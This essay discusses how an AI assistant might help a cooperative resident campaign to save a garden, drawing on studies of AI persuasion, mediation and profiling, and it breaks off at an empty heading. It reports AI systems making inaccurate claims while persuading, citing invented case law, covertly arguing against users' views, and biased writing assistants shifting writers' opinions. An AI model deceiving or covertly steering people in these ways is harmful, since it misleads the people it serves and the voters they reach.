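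People can get worse results from a weaker assistant without noticing. Anthropic also ran versions of its market in which each person was randomly assigned an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person. For the same item, they got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, when the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had been represented once by each model, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Persuading neighbours is very different from haggling over goods, but a household with a weaker assistant may be just as unaware that its letter could have been better.

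Equal access would not remove the gap, because people differ in how well they use the help. *AI and jobs* (2025) summarises an experiment by Roldán-Monés in which 129 undergraduates prepared for short debates, some of them with ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT were 9% more likely to win, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only the top performers benefited. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with the same highly capable model as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. More people preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate (19%). But good advice did not help much when people filtered it through their own judgement, and groups made significantly larger total gains only when they had access to the delegate.

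The assistant cannot fix this by secretly writing worse letters for skilled users, but it can borrow a rule that lawyers follow when the other side is absent. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that a lawyer who addresses a judge without the opponent present must disclose all material facts, including harmful ones, and can break the rule through carelessness as well as deceit. The rule is needed because no one else in the room will supply those facts.

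The open letter doesn't need that rule if it arrives two weeks before the vote and anyone can answer it. But if the resident plans a private presentation to the nine-member board, or a leaflet that goes under doors the night before the vote, the assistant should press the resident to include the garden's repair bill, or to send the leaflet earlier.

### One habit repeated in thousands of groups

A widely used assistant behaves similarly in many groups at once, whereas a neighbour who helps with a letter affects one group's decision. Suppose 10,000 cooperatives like this one hold a vote, and an assistant's habit of praising caution moves one household in each from supporting a change to opposing it. On the coin-flip assumption, one switched vote reverses about one result in eight, so the habit would change roughly 1,200 decisions, and nobody in any of the cooperatives would see a pattern.

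Such habits need not be deliberate. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) warns that systems that give more people access to coaching for job negotiations may also reproduce expectations about who should put advancement first and who should accommodate others. An assistant that advised women to be conciliatory about parking and men to stand firm would tilt parking decisions in men's favor in every building where residents used it.

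Help that looks neutral, such as a balanced summary, can still influence a vote. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide real donations totalling $7,200 among charities. The larger experiment, with 675 people, compared discussions without a facilitator to discussions in which an AI either summarised or asked probing questions. Neither kind of AI significantly increased agreement, which was already high. But groups gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning AI, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising AI, than with no facilitator. The researchers think the AI made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them. They had not designed the study to test for such shifts, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

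If the assistant refused such requests across many groups, it would favour whoever already writes well or controls the agenda. Helping whoever asks spreads the influence among users with different aims, though it favours the side that asks more often. If the assistant instead acted on its own idea of what was good for a cooperative, it would push thousands of cooperatives towards that idea. This is a strong reason for it to work for the user and let what it owes the neighbours limit its methods. Limits such as refusing to invent survey results do no harm when applied across many groups.

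### When the group is deliberating

Before a vote, the resident can reasonably try to win people over. But at a meeting where members are still working out what to do, someone who only wants to win is hardly taking part in the discussion. The assistant should still help the resident make the case, but good preparation for such a meeting also includes the best argument for parking, questions to ask the car owners and some thought about what would change the resident's own mind. If the whole group asks an assistant to run or summarise the discussion, that assistant works for everyone and cannot also be the resident's advocate there.

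The best-known experiment on that shared role used a model that is now old. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator called the Habermas Machine and tested it on 5,734 people in the UK. Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system simulated a ranked-choice election to choose the winning statement, then revised that statement after the members wrote criticisms.

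Seventy-five groups also had a human mediator, who had some training but was not a professional. Participants in these groups preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, rose by about eight points after discussions that used the machine. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of members on average and carried a weight of about 36% in the revised statements, although opinion still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement had won, so the procedure may matter more than the machine.

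Critics question what kind of agreement this is. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the experiment cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the machine found wording that everyone could tolerate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. The system's designers also have to decide what fairness means. A later review, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), notes that changing the rule for combining the predicted rankings could amplify minority voices. In a cooperative, the members should make that choice knowingly.

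AI may be more useful for helping groups share information. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and Rothschild (2025) assigned 1,475 people to 281 live groups, which had to choose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Members held different pieces of the information they needed, a setup called a "hidden profile". Groups had an AI facilitator, a human facilitator, a single message encouraging them to share, or nothing. Members shared more information with the AI facilitator because the least engaged participated more. Parisi and colleagues found no such gain in participation, although many of their participants praised the AI for including everyone. Perhaps a facilitator matters more when a quiet member knows something the others need, such as where the garden's drains run.

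### Offering a compromise

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball shirt, with an AI playing the buyer. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and the rest had none. The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators, and sellers wrote less negative messages after it intervened. A language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched people's judgements moderately for anger and hardly at all for fear. The disputes broke down 47% of the time with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

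Trade-offs work when people care about different things. Hale and Gratch asked each party to divide 100 points among the issues, and measured the potential for trade-offs as one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. In the garden dispute, three of the issues are parking near the door, a place for children to play, and low cost. If a car owner gives them 70, 10 and 20 points and a family gives them 10, 70 and 20, the score is 1 − 1,800/5,400, or about 0.67 on a scale from zero to one. A layout with eight spaces along one wall and an untouched play area might therefore please both. If the two households had identical priorities, the score would be zero.

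The mediators in that experiment could see both lists, but the resident's assistant has only one side's account, so it should suggest asking the car owners what they need rather than predict it. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed the discussions of 100 human groups with AI agents that started from the members' own answers to a logic puzzle. In comparisons designed to score both fairly, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human ones. A simulated discussion among the neighbours may be just as misleading about whether they would agree on the car park.

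An assistant might therefore mention a compromise once, if the resident's description suggests that the sides want different things and there is still time to amend the proposal. Hale and Gratch stress that a mediator should not impose a solution, and an assistant nobody asked to mediate has even less right to push one. If the resident says no, the assistant should drop the subject and write the letter as well as it can. It may be better not to suggest a compromise at all when the resident is defending something they shouldn't have to bargain for, such as wheelchair access through the garden.

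### Telling the group about the help

Speechwriters rarely get credit, and most people would not expect a neighbour to disclose using a spellchecker. Disclosing AI use also has a drawback, which may affect the people who most need help. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. When an AI relayed the junior members' views, the juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors discounted messages they thought came from a machine.

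A duty to label every AI-assisted message would therefore be too broad. Disclosure should depend on what readers rely on. If the letter argues from the paving quote, they can check the quote, and it hardly matters who polished the sentences. If the assistant did the research and the resident hasn't checked it, readers should know, since they will assume that a neighbour vouches for the figures. A story about twenty years of Sundays in the garden has to be the resident's own.

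Deliberation calls for more openness, because members assume that the person speaking understands the argument and could change their mind. A resident who reads out replies that an assistant is composing during the meeting misleads the others about whom they are talking to, but a resident who prepares with an assistant beforehand and then speaks for themselves does not. A group could also agree on a rule for everybody, such as saying when an assistant has drafted a circular, which would make it easier for each member to admit it.

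The assistant can bring up disclosing the AI's help once, when readers would probably care, and can borrow Anthropic's question about whether one would be comfortable disclosing an influence. The resident then decides, unless the cooperative has a rule. If a neighbour asks directly whether AI wrote the letter, the assistant should not help the resident deny it.

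## Writing letters, speeches and rebuttals

The letter to all 60 households is the mildest of the resident's six requests, and an assistant should write it willingly. It should take the most care to get the facts right, as it should in a speech for the members' meeting or a reply to the parking side.

### From rough notes to a draft

The assistant first finds out what the resident wants and knows. A resident who wants to "save the garden" might oppose all parking, or only the scheme on the ballot, which in this example would replace the whole garden with 18 spaces. The best facts come from documents such as the contractor's quote, the surveyor's report and the cooperative's rulebook. The resident's memory and neighbours' gossip are also useful, provided the assistant keeps track of the source of each fact.

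The assistant then looks for the strongest honest case. Residents often bring many arguments, of which perhaps one or two would persuade an undecided neighbour, and the assistant should tell them so. It is giving its own opinion here, so it shouldn't praise a weak argument to please the resident.

The assistant then sets out the parking side's best objections in words that a car owner would accept as fair, and the resident decides how to answer them. Some have no good answer. If a neighbour with a bad hip can't walk from the next street, for example, the resident can admit this in the letter or offer to support one accessible space.

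After drafting the letter, the assistant goes through it sentence by sentence and matches every factual claim to a source. If it finds no source, it asks the resident, words the claim as an estimate, or cuts it. It should be most suspicious of claims it supplied itself. Planning Portal's *Planning news 13 November 2025* (2025) reports that some AI-generated objections to planning applications cited case law and appeal decisions that do not exist. A resident who quoted a made-up court ruling about shared gardens would unknowingly mislead 59 households.

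### When a one-sided letter becomes deceptive

An assistant isn't lying when it argues for the garden at the resident's request, because readers can see that a signed campaign letter takes a side. The resident can choose the side, emphasis and tone, as long as the claims readers will rely on, such as the £60,000 quote, are true.

An invented cost or a false quotation plainly fails this standard. A quotation can also deceive when every word is genuine. Suppose the surveyor wrote that the ground is "unsuitable for parking without new drainage". A letter that quotes only the first three words implies that parking is impossible, when the surveyor concluded that it is possible with new drainage.

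Omissions are harder to judge, because every letter leaves most things out. A reasonable test is whether the missing fact would reverse what readers conclude from something the letter says. Suppose the letter argues that the garden is cheaper than the car park, which needs £60,000 of paving. The garden's back wall needs £9,000 of repairs that the car park would make unnecessary, but the letter may leave this out because the garden is still much cheaper. If the repairs would cost £70,000, leaving them out would make the argument about cost false. Similarly, the letter may leave out the winter flooding unless it tells readers that children play there all year.

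True statements can mislead. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told an AI to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information. In about 15% of conversations, the AI didn't argue for the theory, often because the facts led it to argue against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of a model that wasn't limited to accurate information. Requiring accuracy weakened the AI's case considerably, but it could still persuade people by presenting true facts deceptively.

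Selective evidence can sway even a reader who knows how it was selected. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) draws on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how this works. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 30% chance that the ground is too wet for parking, and will vote for the garden only if that chance reaches 50%. The resident commissions a cautious survey, which always flags wet ground but also flags dry ground three times in seven. It raises a flag 60% of the time (30% + 70% × 3/7), and half of those flags are correct, so a flag brings the neighbour's estimate to exactly 50%. Without anyone lying, the neighbour votes for the garden 60% of the time, although the ground is too wet only 30% of the time.

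The example shows why the resident should explain in the letter how they gathered their evidence, even though real neighbours don't calculate like this and few residents would promise in advance to publish whatever a survey finds. "Nine out of ten people I asked want to keep the garden" means little if the resident asked them in the garden, because people who use it are more likely to want to keep it.

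### The garden letter before and after

Suppose the resident brings this draft:

> The board wants to spend £90,000 of our money destroying the garden. Even the surveyor says the ground is "unsuitable for parking". Nobody I've spoken to wants this, and our children will have nowhere to play. Vote to save our garden before it's too late!

The assistant asks where each claim came from and compares the answers with the documents.

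| Claim in the draft | What the resident's papers and answers show | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| The car park costs £90,000 | The quote is £60,000, and the resident guessed the rest for drainage | Uses the quote and mentions that it leaves out drainage |
| The board wants it | The board put the proposal on the agenda but took no position | Cuts it |
| The ground is "unsuitable for parking" | The surveyor added "without new drainage" | Reports the whole finding |
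| Nobody wants it | The resident spoke to seven neighbours, and two were in favour | Cuts it |
| Children will have nowhere to play | There is a park ten minutes away, across a main road | States the distance and the road |

The revised letter might read:

> Dear neighbours, I hope you'll vote to keep the garden. The car park would cost £60,000, or £1,000 for each household, and it would have 18 spaces for 60 of us. The surveyor found that the ground needs new drainage before anyone can park on it, and the £60,000 quote doesn't cover that. Keeping the garden would mean about £9,000 of repairs to the back wall. My children play there most afternoons, and the nearest park is ten minutes away, across the main road. I know some of you drive round for ages at night looking for a space. I'd like us to ask the council about residents' permits first, and I'm happy to do the paperwork. The quote and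 the survey are in the office if you want to check my figures.

The letter is still one-sided. It doesn't mention that permits may cost money, or that some members would gladly pay £1,000 for a better chance of a space. The test for omissions doesn't require the letter to mention the wall, but it does so because the parking supporters are bound to bring it up. If the resident insists on £90,000, the assistant should decline to write that figure as the price. It can offer "£60,000, and I think drainage could add a lot more" instead.

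### How far a letter moves its readers

Few experiments study letters between neighbours. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest figures, from three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after an exchange with one of 19 AI models. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Some participants read a 200-word message instead. In the version accepted by *Science*, a message by GPT-4o moved readers' ratings by 6.1 points on average, and one by GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved ratings about three points further.

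*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found, in three experiments with 4,829 people, that AI-written messages changed readers' views on policies. These included polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban.

How much an AI changes people's views depends heavily on the subject. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had voters chat with an AI that supported one of two candidates. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, the groups assigned to opposing chatbots ended up only 2.9 points apart on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. The gap was about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and about the same among 2,118 Poles. Each gap combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, so one chatbot's effect is smaller.

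The same team ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, which resembles the garden vote more closely because people were choosing between policies. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for "yes" ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing for "no". Among strong opponents, a chatbot arguing for "yes" raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control group, but this estimate is based on only 99 people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. A chatbot arguing for "no" lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points.

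Most voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump. Members may also have thought little about a parking scheme they first heard of last month, at least if they haven't yet worked out how it would affect their own cars or children.

### More facts and more errors

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made the AI persuasive. They gave the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to moral values and a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points. The plain instruction moved them 8.3 points, and appeals to moral values moved them less than that. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while personalising the argument added less than half a point. When Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to avoid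 facts and evidence, the gaps between the groups shrank to about 4 points in Canada and 2 points in Poland.

The extra facts were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using an AI whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Further training also reduced accuracy. The March version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would move people 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, roughly 30% of them inaccurate.

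The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both studies, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Correcting a false figure in the garden letter should therefore weaken it little. Cutting three claims that nobody can source might reduce its effect by about a point, if the figure of 0.3 per claim carries over from conversations to letters.

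*Just the Facts* (2026) tested an AI that argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. Asking it to be brief halved the length of its replies and removed about a third of its claims, without detectably weakening the effect. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference either, so a letter probably loses little persuasive force by openly taking a side.

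Readers can't be relied on to catch the mistakes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Neighbours have some advantage over these participants because they may have seen the paving quote themselves, but they would probably struggle just as much with a false statement about drainage regulations. The assistant may therefore be the only one who checks the letter's claims.

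### Speeches and rebuttals

AI has a large advantage over people in written argument, but much of it disappears when the AI works at a human pace. The 2026 study compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations about UK policies, typically 14 minutes long. The humans included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 people who had done well in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved people 8.2 points further than the ordinary workers did and 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

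The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds over each. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Forty-three debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, practising against the AI and looking at what it would have written in their place. They improved by only one point, which could be chance. But when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

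A resident who speaks at the members' meeting does so at a human pace too, so an assistant's help with a speech probably gives them much less of this advantage. A three-minute speech is about 400 words, and listeners can't go back to check a number they missed. A resident who listed 37 claims would also have to defend things they hadn't understood. The speech should therefore contain one or two figures that the resident can explain without notes, and the assistant should prepare the resident for questions about those figures.

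The assistant could also give the resident an advantage in the residents' online chat, where the resident can paste in a 300-word reply seconds after a neighbour posts. Each reply may be accurate, but a neighbour typing on a phone can't answer them all, and the others may assume that the neighbour has lost the argument. The assistant should suggest a short reply to the point the neighbour made.

A good rebuttal starts from the opponent's argument as the opponent would put it. Suppose 35 households each own one car, and parking supporters argue that 18 spaces would end the nightly search for parking. The resident could reply that 17 cars would still be on the street. Supporters can check that and answer it, perhaps by saying that 17 cars on the street are better than 35. "The car lobby doesn't care about children" gives them nothing to check and will annoy people the resident still has to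 live with. If the supporters are right, the assistant should say so and help the resident argue that something else matters more.

False rebuttals may work at first. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 1,242 people took part in an online quiz, some as quiz takers and others as paid persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Each was paired with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. The partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human.

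Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it argued for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%), although people already accepted most arguments for right answers, which left less room for a lead. Claude's influence faded over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' did not. The researchers link this decline to people discovering that Claude was unreliable. Neighbours have years to discover the same about a resident, who will want them to believe later letters too.

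### Whether the effect lasts and whether replies cancel it

The effects last but shrink over time. A month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments, reports that about one-third remained in those experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about UK policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero.

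A cooperative's members will usually hear from both sides, whereas participants in these experiments talked to an AI that argued for only one. In the American election experiment, the chatbots for the two candidates shifted voting intentions by similar amounts, 2.1 points towards Kamala Harris and 1.4 towards Donald Trump. If the effects are additive, two equally good letters on opposing sides should roughly cancel out. That is plausible, but showing it would require an experiment that gives the same people both arguments.

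Two equally good letters may not cancel out if they arrive at different times. Suppose each gains its side six points when people read it and keeps 40% of that effect after a month, as the conversations did. If the garden letter arrives a month before the vote and the parking letter arrives on the last evening, the garden letter's effect has fallen to 2.4 points at the vote, while the parking letter still has its full six. Parking gets a 3.6-point advantage from timing alone, and the garden's supporters have no time to reply.

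### From rating points to votes

As a rough guide, a six-point change on an agreement scale can be treated as a six-percentage-point higher chance that each of the other 40 voters chooses the garden, or 2.4 more votes on average. Agreement and votes aren't equivalent, but in the three elections that Lin and colleagues studied, the gaps in stated voting intention were about 0.6 to 1.1 times the gaps in candidate preference.

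On the coin-flip assumption, with the resident's own vote already cast for the garden, the letter changes the odds considerably.

| Situation | Votes gained on average | Chance that the garden wins |
|---|---|---|
| No letter from either side | 0 | 56% |
| Everyone reads the garden letter just before voting | 2.4 | 82% |
| Everyone reads it a month earlier | About 1 | 68% |
| Both sides send equally effective letters that cancel out | 0 | 56% |

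These figures probably overstate what the assistant contributes. The resident could have written a letter without help, so the assistant adds only the difference in effect between that letter and one written with help. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies find AI-written messages at least as persuasive as human ones, while others find them less persuasive. The coin-flip assumption also treats every neighbour as undecided. If 34 of the 40 have already made up their minds, a six-point effect on the remaining six is worth about a third of a vote.

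The participants were also strangers whom researchers paid for their attention, whereas people who receive a letter may throw it away unread. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) shows how much attention matters. In this field experiment, 3,160 American voters received a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, it quietly argued against their existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved them by about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, which could easily be chance. A single, openly persuasive conversation at the end moved other participants by 21 points.

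The chatbot's main difficulty was bringing up basic income. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to encourage conversations about it, 40% of the people the chatbot was supposed to persuade never had one that mentioned it. If 20 neighbours leaned towards parking, a shift of 21 points would change about four votes, and a shift of one point about a fifth of a vote. The letter's effect would fall somewhere between the two, since it raises the subject openly but nobody has to read it to the end.

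Changing a person's view may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI persuaded some participants to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The AI's effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour. Providing information, the best way to change attitudes, changed behaviour less than any of eight other strategies. A letter full of good facts might therefore convince a neighbour but not get them to vote.

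Neighbours can also discuss the letter with each other and ask who stands to gain. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* concerns ChatGPT and economic misconceptions, but a letter may similarly lose persuasive force when a car owner points out that the resident's flat overlooks the garden. Personal ties could also make the letter more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective between people who know each other, which their experiments with strangers could not capture. The table suggests that a few points could matter in a vote this small, but it can't predict the effect of any particular letter.

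### What drafting does to the writer

An assistant that helps a resident write a letter may also change the resident's views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side, which influenced both their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, in which biased autocomplete suggestions also shifted writers' attitudes.

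In those experiments the researchers chose which side the assistant favoured, but here the resident has already chosen the garden. The more likely effect is that a mild preference becomes stronger. Someone who started out thinking the garden was worth keeping may, by the third draft, be unable to see why anybody would want a parking space. That would do little harm to the letter, but it would make the resident a worse participant in the meeting, where members are supposed to listen as well as argue.

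The resident may also come across as more extreme than they are. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, then edited AI-written versions until these reflected their views. About 10,000 other people rated both versions without knowing which was which. The writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales when they used AI. They also seemed clearer, friendlier, better educated and richer.

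Most writers did not want to seem more extreme, yet they edited the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Warning a new group of writers about the distortion did not reliably change how often they edited the AI's version or preferred it. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration either. In a cooperative, an exaggerated letter could backfire, because neighbours who know the resident as a mild person with doubts may wonder who wrote it, or conclude that positions have hardened and compromise is not worth discussing.

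Röttger and colleagues found an average distortion of 4.8 points across their rating scales when the AI rewrote a full paragraph by the writer, compared with 10.2 when it had bullet points and 10.5 when it had only a number showing how far the writer agreed. The assistant should therefore ask the resident for a rough version in their own words before drafting, and keep their doubts in the letter unless they choose to remove them.

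## Profiling opponents and tailoring messages to them

After asking for the letter and the rebuttals, the resident asks for private notes on each neighbour. Making such notes is profiling, which means collecting information about a particular person to predict or influence what they will do. Profiling usually leads to tailoring messages to each person.

Profiling opponents and tailoring messages to them can both be harmless. A resident who remembers that the man in flat 12 asked about drainage has a small profile of him, and a note answering his question is a tailored message. An assistant that refused all requests for help with either would turn away people who only want to listen properly, so it has to work out what kind of notes the resident wants.

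### What "notes on my neighbours" can mean

The simplest notes record what people have already said in front of other members. The resident provides minutes, recollections of open meetings and posts from the residents' group chat, and the assistant lists positions and unanswered questions. This carries little risk beyond misquoting someone or holding them to an old passing remark. The assistant should help, give the date and source of each remark, and write "not known" for a neighbour who hasn't spoken.

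Notes on interests go further, because they cover what each household stands to gain or lose even if nobody has mentioned it. The resident supplies facts that anyone in the building can see, such as who owns a car and whose windows face the garden, and the assistant makes a table of how the plan would affect each flat. The main danger is stereotyping. The assistant might assume that a mother of two mostly wants somewhere for her children to play, when she may care more about unloading her shopping. The assistant should help here too, but label its guesses and suggest asking the neighbour.

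A personal file combines sources that the neighbour never expected anyone to combine, such as an old planning objection, a relative's Instagram account and a remark from the treasurer about arrears. An AI can also guess things from someone's old posts that they never stated, such as their age or politics. The file may contain errors, other people may get hold of it, and it will still exist when the households later argue about the roof. Members who learn that a neighbour keeps files on them may also stop speaking freely at meetings. The assistant should decline to search for or compile these details, even when each one is public. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule on dossiers, which applies only when the purpose is harmful.

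The resident lists the neighbours' weaknesses, adds some amateur psychology, and asks how best to pressure each person. The list may contain no secrets, since half the building may know who is lonely or who can't bear a quarrel. But a neighbour who gives in to guilt or fear has voted without getting a reason to, and the resident has wronged them even if the garden loses the vote. The assistant should refuse this part of the request, as OpenAI's specification has it refuse to write the letter that plays on John's insecurities.

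Most residents won't say which of these they want, and may not have thought about it. The assistant can start with positions and interests and briefly say what it left out.

### Five neighbours

Suppose the resident types in rough notes on five people.

| Neighbour | The resident's notes | What the assistant keeps | What it leaves out or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin | Two cars. Asked in March what drainage would cost, and nobody answered. Behind on the service charge, according to the treasurer | Two cars; his question is still open | The arrears |
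| Ayesha | Two small boys, ground floor, faces the garden. Never comes to meetings. Older boy in hospital last year, from her sister's Instagram | Her flat would face the parking spaces; her view is not known | The hospital stay, and any message built on fear for her son |
| Stefan | Told the meeting he can't walk from the next street because of his hip. Might sell up if this drags on | He needs to park near the door | The speculation about selling |
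| Maureen | Undecided. Widowed in the spring. Her husband Frank planted the roses | Undecided; the plan would remove the roses | Any appeal to her grief |
| Ruth | Leans towards parking. Hates rows, so she'll give in if we keep at her | Leans towards parking; prefers a note to a doorstep conversation | The plan to wear her down |

The treasurer should not have told the resident about Colin's arrears, and the resident doesn't need to know about them. The letter to every household already gives the cost of the scheme as £1,000 each, so Colin can work out for himself whether he can afford it. If the resident sent him a private note emphasising the cost "for anyone who's already behind", he would realise that the resident knew about his arrears, and he could reasonably take the note as a threat. His question about drainage does deserve a note: "You asked in March what the drainage would cost.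 The £60,000 quote doesn't include it. I've asked the contractor for a figure and I'll send it to you, whatever it is."

Stefan's hip stays in because he gave it as a reason himself. Supporting an accessible space would address his concern better than a cleverly worded message.

A considerate neighbour who knew that Ruth dislikes arguments would put a note through her door and not press for an answer, but this resident meant to use that dislike against her. The assistant can't make the resident forget it, but it can write one note and decline to write the next eight.

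The assistant has little information about Ayesha. She might hate having engines under her windows, or she might be glad of a place to park while she gets two boys indoors. The assistant should suggest that the resident ask her.

### Whether personal information makes messages more persuasive

The experiment that most strongly suggested an AI can exploit personal data is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans take part in 600 ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4, now a very old model. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants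 rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

Participants facing GPT-4 with the personal facts had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent than participants facing a human without them. GPT-4 was therefore the more persuasive of the two in 64.4% of comparisons that weren't ties (odds of 1.812 to one). Compared with humans who lacked the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher for GPT-4 without the facts and 15.7% lower for humans with them, but either difference could easily be due to chance. The humans also had very little time to use the facts.

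The 81.2% compares an informed AI with an uninformed human, so it combines the effect of the facts with the effect of using an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts would separate these effects. The original article reported a statistically significant difference in that comparison (P = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, acknowledged a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the facts raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07). By the same arithmetic as before, informed GPT-4 would win about 60% of untied comparisons with uninformed GPT-4, with an interval from 49% to 69%. The facts may well have helped, but the corrected result does not establish that they did.

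Larger experiments have found small gains or none. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. Some participants read a generic message by GPT-4, and others read one it had tailored to information they had given. Every approach moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average, and the tailored messages did not do clearly better. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* also found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 had targeted, regardless of which attributes it used or how many. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) did find that personalising an argument increased its effect, but by only 0.43 points.

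Other studies have found some benefit from tailoring. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) ran four studies and found that political ads matched to readers' personalities were somewhat more effective than others. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more than generic ones in one of two studies.

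### Why the findings differ

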